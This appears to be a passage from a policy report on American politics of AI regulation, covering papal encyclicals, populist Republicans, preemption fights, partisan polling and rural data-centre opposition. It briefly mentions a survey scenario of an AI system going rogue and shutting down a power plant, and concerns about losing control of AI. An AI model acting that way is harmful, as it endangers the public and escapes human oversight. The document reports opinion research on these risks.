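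Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, published in the journal *Climatic Change*. They used telephone interviews with 1,381 American adults in the week before the encyclical's release and another 1,374 shortly afterwards. Interviewers asked how serious people thought climate change was, how credible they found the Pope on the subject, and whether they had heard of the encyclical, which only about a fifth had.

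People who had heard of the climate encyclical were no more concerned about climate change overall than people who had not, but they were more divided. Liberals who knew of it were more concerned than other liberals, and conservatives who knew of it were less concerned than other conservatives. The most conservative Catholics who knew of it rated the Pope's credibility on climate change about half a point lower, on a five-point scale, than those who did not.

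Li and colleagues explain this as cross-pressure. A conservative Catholic who hears his Pope and his political allies disagree about climate change can change his own view, live with the disagreement, or decide that popes know little about climate science. The last option is the easiest because he can still revere the Pope in matters of faith.

The study is good evidence that *Laudato Si'* did not quickly win over conservatives, but weaker evidence that it drove them away. The study did not randomly assign people to hear about the encyclical. Those who follow politics closely are more likely both to have heard of it and to hold their own side's standard view, so they might have been just as divided without it. The interviews also ended within weeks, before most priests could have preached about the subject more than once or twice.

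*The Francis Effect* (2015), by Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues, reported a more positive effect. It compared surveys of Americans from the spring of 2015 and that autumn, after Francis had also visited the United States. Worry about global warming had risen, particularly among Catholics, and 35% of Catholics said the Pope's position had influenced their views, compared with 17% of all Americans. However, people are poor judges of what influenced them, and Catholics may feel they should say they agree with the Pope. Concern could also have risen for other reasons in the months before the Paris climate conference.

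An experiment avoids these problems. In *Brief exposure to Pope Francis heightens moral beliefs about climate change*, Schuldt, Pearson and colleagues (2017) showed a picture of Francis to a random subset of 1,212 Americans before asking them about the climate. Those who saw it, including Republicans, were more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue. But seeing a photograph for a few seconds is very different from hearing a conservative radio host criticise the Pope for a week. The experiment suggests that a pope can affect whether people see a problem as moral, at least briefly, but it does not show that they will then support a law.

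These results could all be right. Francis may have led some people to see climate change as a moral question, particularly those who liked him and had no strong view on the issue, while people with firm political loyalties interpreted his message to fit what they already believed.

For AI, the main question is how many people still have no firm view. By 2015, Republicans and Democrats had disagreed about the climate for years, and conservative Catholics knew their side's position before Francis published his encyclical on it. The parties are less clearly divided over superintelligence, so Leo's readers face less conflict between party and church. This would change if Trump and his allies made opposition to Leo's proposals a test of loyalty. Leo also starts with fewer admirers than Francis had and a more open quarrel with an American president.

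Campaigners could reduce the risk by using different messengers in different places. A Catholic school or hospital deciding which AI systems to buy has good reason to consult *Magnifica Humanitas*, and its staff will not find quotes from the Pope strange. In a Baptist church in Alabama, the same argument about concentrated power would probably be better received if campaigners cited a verse from Genesis and left out the Pope's name. This is not deceitful as long as they do not hide the source when asked, but it gives up much of the publicity that only a pope can attract.

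*Rerum Novarum* is a more encouraging precedent than *Laudato Si'* because it gave the labour movement moral support for generations. Catholics drew on it to found unions, write textbooks and draft laws. A survey in the summer of 1891, soon after it was published, could not have measured these effects. Its influence took decades to build, and the companies trying to build superintelligence hope to finish much sooner.

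## Trump voters, right-wing populists and the politics of AI regulation

Some of Donald Trump's best-known supporters now want to defend workers against AI, much as Leo XIII defended industrial workers in *Rerum Novarum*. They disagree with Trump, who wants companies to build AI as fast as they can. Lasting bipartisan support for limits on AI depends largely on which side Republican voters take.

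### The populist case

Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, hosts *War Room*, a show with a devoted following among Trump's most committed supporters. He accuses technology billionaires of building "techno-feudalism", in which a few people own the machines and everyone else depends on them. He has also complained that opening a nail salon in Washington involves more rules than building AI, which he describes as the most dangerous technology in history.

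Joe Allen, who has covered transhumanism for *War Room*, thinks the billionaires want to change human nature as well as the economy. He wrote *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* (2023). He thinks the wish to merge people with machines has become a religion among the wealthy, with superintelligence as its god.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri criticizes AI in ordinary political terms. In a speech to a conservative conference in September 2025, he said AI was working "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and would "install a rich and powerful elite".

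All three men accept the first step of the AI risk argument, that companies are trying to build machines that outperform people at most valuable work. They also agree that the companies are moving recklessly, and they fear that most people will lose power over their own future. But the populists object to the goals of the people who own the AI systems, so their case would be just as strong if developers could set a system's goals perfectly.

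If a company built a superintelligence that reliably did whatever its owners asked, many AI safety researchers would be relieved that it was under control, though some would worry about the owners. Steve Bannon would probably see it as the worst outcome. The two camps would also disagree about a licensing system that let the three most careful companies continue. They can agree on a ban because it would prevent both an uncontrolled superintelligence and one controlled by a billionaire.

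Allen's subject, transhumanism, also makes an alliance harder. Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and several other early advocates of the AI risk argument shared his hopes for overcoming human limits. Allen's readers could easily see them as a dissenting faction of the elite they oppose.

Hawley has gone furthest in combining the two cases. With Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, he introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers to submit advanced AI systems to a federal testing programme before release. Testers would look for signs that people could lose control of a system. Hawley has also sponsored bills on job losses and on chatbots for children, so a supporter can agree with him on AI without thinking about superintelligence.

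### Five quotations without names

Toscano and Stone (2026) tested the populist message on voters in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, in a national sample plus extra respondents from Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Respondents read unattributed quotations from five public figures in random order.

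| Speaker | Gist of the quotation | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment and respect life | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and empowers an elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and greatly improve lives | 38% |
| David Sacks | America should cut red tape and help its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

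Almost as many voters disagreed with Andreessen's statement (31%) as agreed with it. Only 18% disagreed with Altman and 21% with Sacks, while 44% neither agreed nor disagreed in each case. Many voters apparently had no firm view on either the promise of AI or the case for deregulating it.

Leo's lead over Hawley is weak evidence about which argument is stronger. In the quoted sentence, Leo asks the people who build AI to be conscientious, which nearly any technology executive could endorse. Hawley accuses somebody in his, so his 44% is arguably the more impressive result, though it is short of a majority. None of the five quotations mentions losing control of AI.

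Hiding the names kept respondents from simply backing their own side, but it also meant the survey could not measure how knowing the source affects people's responses. A Democrat who agreed with Hawley's words might reject them after learning they were his. Toscano and Stone could have measured this effect by showing the names to a random half of the sample.

The questions about penalties came closer to the AI risk argument. Respondents were asked whether a company should face major fines if its AI caused various harms. If an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, 69% wanted such fines. About as many wanted them if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide (70%) or gave instructions to a terrorist (70%), and fewer did for a serious error in a legal case (58%). Loss of control worries people as much as other grave harms when the question describes a specific accident.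 Fines are imposed after the damage, though, so they don't address a catastrophe that nobody survives.

### What red-state Trump voters want from candidates

Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment on how a candidate's position on AI affects support. Each respondent considered either the Democratic or the Republican candidate for Congress in their district, and learned that this candidate supported one of three policies:

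- making AI companies liable for harms to children
- limiting the power of states to regulate AI, which is preemption
- speeding up permits for power plants that supply AI data centres

The researchers assigned the party and the policy at random. Respondents said whether the policy made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The score for each combination of party and policy was the share who said "more likely" minus the share who said "less likely."

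Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties almost everywhere. Trump voters strongly favoured Republicans who supported it. Candidates' positions on power-plant permits made little difference to Republican voters nationally.

Republican voters nationally were close to neutral on preemption, but their views differed by state. In the 17 states where Trump had his highest vote shares in 2024, both Trump voters and Harris voters viewed Republican candidates who supported preemption very negatively, while Republicans in blue states favoured such candidates.

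One possible explanation is that Trump voters in red states usually have a Republican state government and trust it more than Washington, while those in blue states expect their legislatures to write bad laws. Wade, the Nebraska rancher, could oppose preemption without caring much about AI. If so, the finding partly reflects views on federalism, and campaigners for an international treaty cannot count on the same voters for support.

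Random assignment makes the comparison between policies fair, but the survey measures only what people say they would do. Toscano and Stone themselves advise treating reports of vote-switching with some skepticism. They also grouped all 50 states by Trump's vote share after noticing that Republicans in their focus states differed from Republicans elsewhere, so another survey should check the pattern before anyone relies on it. The survey also did not tell respondents that Trump supports preemption, which a real candidate would surely mention.

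The institute had publicly opposed preemption before it ran the survey. Its researchers say they tried to word every question neutrally, and some respondents complained that the survey was biased in favour of AI. The institute's opposition to preemption is more evident in the conclusions, where Toscano and Stone write that no pro-AI position helps elected officials politically, although they also report that blue-state Republicans prefer candidates who back preemption.

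### The preemption fights in Congress

By the time of that survey, Republican leaders had failed twice to get preemption through Congress. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium when she voted for the bill and would have opposed it.

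In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas led the push for the moratorium, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the Republican resistance. She briefly accepted a shorter version, then turned against it. According to Politico's *Poll*, she argued that Congress had to pass protections of its own before it could stop states from protecting people, and named "Tennessee creators and precious children". Bannon and Hawley also campaigned against the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

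The vote makes the coalition look more united than it was, since many senators switched once the moratorium was clearly going to lose. Democrats wanted to keep state consumer protections, Blackburn wanted to protect musicians from AI imitations, and governors wanted to keep their powers. People worried about superintelligence were one group among many. These groups did not have to agree on what AI law should contain, because leaving the states alone satisfied all of them.

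Republican leaders tried and failed again that autumn with the annual defence bill. By then the White House was considering an executive order against state AI laws. The Daily Herald describes growing resistance from Republicans including Hawley, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who thought the rapid growth of AI could undermine the party's populist appeal. In December Trump signed an order telling federal lawyers to challenge state laws in court and his advisers to draft a light national framework for Congress, but an order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

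The argument then moved to the states. The White House told Republican legislators in Utah that it categorically opposed an AI safety bill from one of their colleagues, Doug Fiefia. Fiefia complained to Politico about "an unelected federal bureaucrat" interfering in local matters, a phrase conservatives more often use about Democrats. In Florida, DeSantis's proposed AI "bill of rights" failed.

Toscano and Stone found that 62% of voters wanted states to be free to regulate AI, while Politico found that 59% of Trump voters thought the federal government should set the rules and only 24% preferred the states. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a voter can want a national law and still object to blocking state laws while there isn't one, as Blackburn did.

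### A statement and a bill

The superintelligence statement, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published in October 2025, went much further than asking for state laws to be left alone. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it. So did Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Almost any reader can find someone on this list they trust, though most can also find someone they strongly dislike.

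The sentence could attract such a mixed group of signatories because it leaves out almost everything they would argue about, including who would enforce the prohibition, who would judge the scientific consensus, and what would happen to a country that refused. Bannon's signature shows that he is willing to side with Rice on this question, but not that his listeners would accept inspectors in American data centres or that they have heard of the statement.

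In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

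The bill is a good test of FLI's boast that Bannon and Sanders are fighting for the same thing. Both oppose superintelligence, but a new federal department with power over private companies would be hard to defend on *War Room*, and Wade would oppose it from the start. Casar's narrower ban might have a better chance with Republicans because it prohibits one activity and could rely on existing agencies. But Republican voters will see any bill with Sanders's name on it as a Democratic one.

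### Are the parties moving apart?

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2023, but the gap then narrowed for a while. Pew Research Center found that year that 46% of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 52% of all adults. Pew's later figures, reported by Mahoning Matters, put Democrats at 51% in 2025 and imply about 50% for Republicans.

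By spring 2026 Democrats were clearly more negative about AI than Republicans. In an NBC News poll that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, 56% of Democrats viewed AI negatively and 20% positively, while Republicans were evenly split, at 33% each. Fox News found that 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably.

Quinnipiac University Poll asked national samples four of the same questions eleven months apart, in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and its March 2026 successor of the same name. Comparing the answers shows more about how this happened.

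| Share who think that... | Republicans, 2025 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2025 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 57% | 59% | 83% | 88% |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily life | 46% | 52% | 50% | 59% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 51% | 61% | 65% | 78% |
| The people leading AI do not represent their interests | 29% | 35% | 37% | 54% |

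Republicans and Democrats both became more negative on every question, and the gap between them grew by only three points on each of the first three. If each poll included about 400 Republicans and 400 Democrats, a gap could easily change by as much as ten points by chance. Only the last gap changed by more than that, growing from 8 points to 19.

The answers about daily life also explain how Republicans could become both warmer toward AI and more worried about it. The share of Republicans without an opinion fell by half, so the share expecting more good than harm rose from 36% to 39% even as the share expecting more harm also grew. Democrats who made up their minds mostly turned against AI.

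Republicans still worry about AI, whereas in the climate dispute the share of Republicans who saw evidence of warming fell sharply within two years. Democrats have become much more suspicious of the people in charge of AI, perhaps because so many technology executives have allied themselves with Trump. The Washington Times reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

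By autumn 2026, the size of the gap depended heavily on the question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) draws on AP-NORC Center interviews with 2,140 adults in late September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers the same month, as does *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours stricter rules, asked about compulsory testing, and its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) gives the results by party.

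| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| Government should review advanced models before release | 70% | 62% | AIPI |
| Safety should come before innovation | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |

Like the conservatives in the Engagious focus groups, Republicans are much less alarmed than Democrats but want nearly the same precautions. Labow also reports that similar shares of both parties want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. But "human control" is a vague goal, and people who share it could still disagree about whether to halt superintelligence development.

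No question in the table covers extinction. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, has the clearest recent question on it. In that poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing it (33%). The populists' focus on the people behind AI is closer to majority opinion than the AI risk argument is.

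### The China question

Republican support for AI safety weakens when it means losing to China. In May 2026, Politico asked 2024 Trump voters to choose between making AI safe and well regulated, even if China developed it faster, and developing it as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Among those who did not identify with Trump's MAGA movement, 54% chose safety, while MAGA voters split evenly, 42% to 42%.

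The MAGA voters were also less likely to think that AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, by 42% to 51%. This is a problem for Bannon, because his natural audience is the part of the Trump coalition least convinced by his argument. Still, only 13% of all Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI altogether.

The division persisted into September. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a later Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether slowing down to reduce that risk was acceptable if the United States might fall behind. Trump voters were particularly keen to keep the lead.

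A voter can consistently fear both superintelligence and China, because if China would build a dangerous superintelligence anyway, an American halt might change only which country's system causes the catastrophe. AI safety organisations usually propose an agreement that binds both countries, and Republicans seem more open to one than Peter Thiel's warnings about world government would suggest. In *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, 77% of Republican voters supported Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China. The question named Trump as the negotiator, and Republicans might respond very differently to an agreement from a Democratic president.

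### How much depends on Trump?

People often adopt the positions of leaders they already trust, especially on subjects they know little about. Axios (2026) suggests that Trump's enthusiasm for AI might be reassuring Republicans in this way. In its May poll with Harris, 44% of Republicans said they had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

Age and work could account for some of the difference. Young voters lean towards the Democrats and have more reason to fear for entry-level jobs. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 37% of Democrats were very or somewhat worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 21% of Republicans. A third of the Republicans were not working, a slightly higher share than among Democrats, but this explains only a little of the gap.

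Better evidence comes from the spring of 2026, when the White House began to consider compulsory safety tests for new AI models. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports a poll of 1,000 people on 7 May. When the question described the tests as a White House proposal, 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters supported them. The two groups were equally supportive of safety tests in questions that didn't mention the White House.

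AIPI's June survey has a similar pattern. Republican support for government testing stayed between 61% and 66% across six differently worded questions. Democratic support was 56% when respondents were told that the federal government was already working with companies on tests, 64% when they were told that White House officials were considering a formal review, and 76% when the question compared a safety review to the approval of new drugs and mentioned only unnamed "officials".

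In both surveys, mentioning Trump's administration seems to have put off Democrats more than it attracted Republicans. The questions also differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive. Most Republicans already supported testing without Trump, and his endorsement might drive away Democrats, which would be an odd result for campaigners who court him because they think only he can win over Republicans.

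Neither survey shows what happens when Trump attacks a safety measure. He gave his supporters a reason to reconsider in September 2026, when he "raged online" against so-called doomers (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 2026). At the end of the month he announced a deal under which AI companies would police themselves. The companies agreed to voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments, in place of new federal rules (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026).

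Many Republicans had not followed any of this closely. In *Trump and AI*, a survey that began on 15 September, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. When asked whether he put innovation or safety first, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% did not know. Republicans can't follow Trump's position if they don't know what it is, and he has changed it often. If he settled on opposing safety laws and repeated it for a year, Republican opinion could still change substantially. A pollster could measure this effect by telling a random half of Republican respondents that Trump opposes compulsory testing, then asking all of them whether they support it.

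Neither party has a clear lead on AI yet. In September, three pollsters asked which party would handle it better. The New York Times and Siena had Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%, according to Rothschild. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. AP-NORC also reported "neither party" as an answer, which 39% chose, compared with 23% for the Democrats and 21% for the Republicans.

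Republicans who disagree with Trump about AI may also keep voting as before. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all respondents put AI among their two most important issues. The poll came before the break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings of September, either of which may have made AI a higher priority for voters.

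## Rural opposition to data centres and the claim that China pays for it

Few voters rank AI among their top issues, but many will spend an evening trying to stop a data centre, a complex of computers that companies use to train and run AI. farmdoc daily (2026), a farm economics site at the University of Illinois, cites Pew Research Center figures that help explain why so many of these disputes are now rural. Urban areas have 87% of existing data centres, but developers plan to put 67% of the planned ones in rural communities.

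Local opponents of data centres have had considerable success. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) counts 603 restrictions that local governments in 445 counties adopted between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them in 2026. Some investors and officials claim that China is paying for this opposition, but they have produced very little evidence.

### The Stratos project

Box Elder County, in the north-west corner of Utah, has roughly 60,000 people and votes heavily Republican. In April 2026 its residents learned that Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and a star of *Shark Tank*, wanted to build a data centre there with its own gas-fired power plant. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put the cost of the project, called Stratos, at $100 billion. The site covered 40,000 acres, about the area of Washington, D.C., although the Utah Governor's Office's *FAQ on Stratos Project* says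 most of that land would remain undeveloped. At full size the complex would need up to 9 gigawatts of power, more than twice what the state uses.

The project's sponsor was the Military Installation Development Authority, a state agency that promotes development with some military connection. The agency needed the consent of the three county commissioners. In KUER's *Box Elder’s commissioners felt their hands were tied* (2026), Commissioner Lee Perry says the commissioners were the last to know about the plans. But Carlisle (2026) reported in *County commissioners had two meetings about Stratos data center* that the agency emailed them on 26 March and that they met about the project twice before the public heard of it. Both accounts could be true, since people had been talking about O'Leary's offers to local ranchers since February.

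On 4 May about a thousand people came to the county fairgrounds to hear the commissioners vote. The commissioners refused to take public comments, and the crowd shouted at them. "For hell's sakes, grow up," Commissioner Boyd Bingham told the crowd. The commissioners then left the room, finished the meeting by video and approved the project unanimously. According to Utah Public Radio's *Box Elder County approved the largest data center in the country* (2026), they had negotiated conditions, including a noise limit of 55 decibels and rules to keep the night sky dark.

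Perry argued that refusing would have been worse. The land was unzoned, so the developer could have built something there without giving the county any guarantees. Perry said the commissioners had spent two years trying to get residents to zone their property. Wade, the Nebraska rancher, would have resisted zoning too, because it lets officials decide what he may do with his land. But without zoning, Box Elder County had little power to turn O'Leary down.

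Residents applied for a referendum and appealed when the county refused. In June O'Leary agreed to halve the project and admitted that he had "screwed up" its launch. It was unclear whether he would halve the data centre itself or only the land around it. Perry and Bingham lost their Republican primaries that month, and KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers* names the dispute as a factor. On 2 December the commissioners banned large data centres from the unincorporated parts of the county and zoned the remaining land. The ban does not apply to Stratos.

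### Water, taxes and being ignored

The best fieldwork on the dispute is New Lines Magazine's *The AI Boom Sparks a Rural Rebellion in Utah*. Its reporter, whose ancestors helped settle the county, spent three weeks back in the state. Brenna Williams, a retired econometrician and a Republican who led the referendum campaign, was angriest about money. The developers would pay an energy tax of 0.5% instead of 6%, while a county property tax rise a few years earlier had hit her retired neighbours hard. Her husband objected that officials had told people to stop watering their lawns to save the shrinking Great Salt Lake, then backed a project that would drill wells beside it.

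Odell Rinderknecht runs cattle a few miles from the data centre site and thought the wells could dry up the spring his valley depends on. James Stambridge, a mechanic, said he had stepped away from a far-right militia to oppose the data centre. He wanted to know why it had to be so big and who was getting the money.

None of the residents quoted in the article mentions AI escaping human control. Neither do those in *The small Utah county fighting a massive data center*, an episode of the public radio programme On Point. Leia Larsen, who covered the dispute for the Salt Lake Tribune, said in the episode that she had noticed "AI fatigue", meaning that people did not see enough benefit from AI to justify the cost. Reporters choose whom to quote and may not have asked about superintelligence, but a reporter who spent three weeks hearing objections to an AI project would have had good reason to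 quote anyone who brought up human extinction.

Some local objections were poorly founded. Williams told On Point that other data centres had increased cancer and heart disease, but gave no evidence. Ben Abbott, an environmental scientist at Brigham Young University who opposes Stratos, considers most fears about data centres and water overblown, because the 35 already in Utah use a fraction of a percent of the state's supply. But residents had very little information about how much water Stratos itself would use. Estimates ranged from about 1,000 to 50,000 acre-feet a year, and the developer had not published a detailed plan or an environmental study that could settle the matter.

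Some ranchers also disliked the protest. Tim Douglas, who farms about five miles from the site, was angry that people had come up from Salt Lake City to shout about land they did not own. He feared that if they stopped his neighbour from selling to O'Leary, they would soon tell him what to do with his fields.

National surveys show similar worries. In a University of Illinois and Purdue University survey of about 1,000 adults, rural residents were more concerned about data centres than urban and suburban residents were (Cross, 2026). More than half of them were "very worried" about household power bills, according to Hutch Post. Semafor reports the reasons opponents gave Gallup, and the pollster Lundry reports a survey by TrueDot.ai.

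| Survey (2026) | Who answered | Leading worries |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois and Purdue, February | Rural residents | Electricity costs, then loss of farmland, then water |
| Gallup, spring | Opponents of a local data centre | Drain on resources (half), quality of life (22%), higher costs (a fifth) |
| TrueDot.ai, October | Registered voters | Electricity bills (23%), AI harms (15%), grid strain (15%), water (13%) |

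"AI harms" is the only item in the table that could include losing control of AI, but it could equally mean lost jobs or chatbots that hurt children. So the 15% probably overstates how many people had the AI risk argument in mind. In the same survey, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% said the data centres themselves had.

### Ballots and polls

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). In Wilmington, Ohio, the council had rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centres. Voters overturned the rezoning with about 80% of the vote, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88% voted for restrictions.

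The closest result was in Sprigg Township, Ohio, where zoning passed with 53% of 627 votes. Adopting it was the only way residents could get a say over a data centre planned for an old power plant. Restrictions failed only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a measure that did not use the words "data center" but would have required an independent review and a public hearing before any large industrial project.

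Lundry concludes that people readily vote against a data centre they can picture but are much less sure about a procedure. Distrust of government could produce the same pattern, because zoning and review boards give officials power over everyone's projects, including small ones such as barns.

Opinion turned against data centres quickly before these votes. Heatmap, an energy and climate news site, has polled registered voters four times with the same question about a data centre near them. In August 2025, 43% were in favour and 42% against. By May 2026, support had fallen to 21% and opposition had risen to 71% (Masley, 2026, *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*). Opposition reached 75% in August 2026.

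NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) gives some of the August results by group. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 63 percentage points among rural voters and by 43 points among Republicans. Rural voters lean Republican, so party cannot explain why they were more opposed than Republicans in general. One possible reason is that developers are considering their land for data centres.

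Money does not seem to win people over. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) describes an October poll of 2,500 registered voters in which a majority said they would refuse a one-time payment of any size in exchange for a data centre nearby. A hypothetical payment is easier to refuse than a real one, but residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, turned down a developer's real offer of $10,000 each, which some compared to a bribe.

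This broad opposition may not have decided the congressional elections held on the same day. TrueDot.ai found that only 3% of voters named data centres as the most important issue in their vote. OpenAI, which needs data centres, paid for that survey, but Heatmap also concluded in *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) that the issue had probably flipped few votes.

### The accusation against two Utah groups

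In May 2026 the Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, said that opposition to data centres was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR, in *The theory taking the rich by storm*, that similar claims were spreading among wealthy technology investors, many of whom had invested in AI. On the podcast *All-In*, the fund manager Gavin Baker said there seemed to be a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party. In June the Republican chairman of the House energy committee asked the FBI director and two presidential advisers to brief him on the matter.

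O'Leary made the most specific accusation. On Fox News on 11 May, a week after the vote in Box Elder, he said his staff had examined internet addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah" working for China. He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a left-leaning non-profit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that works for Democratic candidates, along with several of their current and former staff. He had also blamed Chinese-linked actors for many apparently bot-written comments on his social media accounts, according to Fortune (2026). That amounts to an accusation of astroturfing, which means presenting paid or organised activity as spontaneous public opinion.

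Both groups denied the claim. O'Leary had spoken of millions of dollars from China, but NPR checked the non-profit's tax documents and found revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in other years of the past decade. Gabi Finlayson of Elevate Strategies said her firm had posted about the data centre but was not leading the campaign against it. The campaign's leaders, including Williams, came from Box Elder. Asked whether anyone had paid her, Williams said the only paid foreigner involved was O'Leary.

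On 25 June O'Leary said he had "no evidence" that China funded the two organisations or the three people he had named. He later confirmed to FOX 13 that he had received a legal demand letter before issuing the correction, so he may have been trying to avoid a lawsuit more than reconsidering the facts. Several Fox hosts apologised on air, according to TechSpot's *Fox apologizes after Mr. Wonderful accuses data center opponents of China ties*. On 15 July Finlayson and Joshua Kanter, the non-profit's founder, sued O'Leary and Fox News for defamation, according to KPCW's *Utahns sue O’Leary, Fox News over ‘smear campaign’* (2026). Fox told Utah News Dispatch that it had corrected the record on every programme where O'Leary made the claims and would "vigorously defend" itself.

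### Attempted influence and proven effect

O'Leary did not support his accusation, but in June 2026 OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT the previous winter to write posts against data centres. The operators posed as Americans and complained about energy demand and rising electricity costs. OpenAI thought they belonged to a private Chinese technology firm that worked for provincial governments.

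This is good evidence of an attempt to influence the debate, but the posts attracted little attention, which is evidence against a large effect. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, said the debate already existed and that his team had seen no signs that the operators succeeded. OpenAI had a commercial interest in finding the opposite, since a successful Chinese campaign would have discredited opponents of the data centres OpenAI needs.

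Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, published a broader analysis of Russian, Chinese and Iranian activity in the first half of 2026. The company warned that this activity could stall permits and radicalise opponents. In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Richards (2026) examined the examples and found little outright fabrication. In most of them, foreign outlets or accounts had translated or reposted American journalism, such as thermal images of data centres from the broadcaster PBS, often for readers outside the United States. When Richards asked about the effects, Alethea replied that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact" and that suggesting otherwise would be dishonest.

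Masley also reviewed reports alleging foreign influence, including some from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that was among the first to promote paying residents to accept data centres. He found critical coverage in Chinese state media, some ineffective bot accounts, and a billionaire aligned with the Communist Party who funds fringe left-wing groups in the United States. He accepts that such groups helped block data centres in one or two places, alongside many angry locals. These cases are the strongest evidence that foreign influence had an effect, though the locals might have won without the groups' help.

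Masley describes himself as pro-market and regrets his generation's hostility to building things, so his doubts about China's role are more persuasive than they would be from a campaigner against data centres.

To establish an effect, a researcher would have to show that people who saw the foreign posts turned against data centres more than similar people who did not. Neither OpenAI nor Alethea attempted this. The speed of the change in opinion does not establish an effect either, because Americans had other reasons to change their minds. *The Backlash to the Boom* (Meyer, 2026) reports that the share of people in Heatmap's polls who blamed data centres for rising electricity prices went from 28% in August 2025 to 53% in May 2026. Foreign accounts were repeating that complaint, but so were American newspapers and people who had just received their electricity bills.

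### Who spread the conspiracy narrative

A cabinet secretary, a celebrity investor and a fund manager on a popular business podcast spread the unproven story that China pays for the opposition, although researchers usually look for conspiracy belief among people who distrust institutions. The people it accused were often distrustful residents of conservative counties. Those who spread the story had something to gain, since Richards observes that dissent is easier to dismiss once somebody has tied it to a foreign power. Believing that China organised a protest also lets an investor avoid considering whether he should have held a public hearing.

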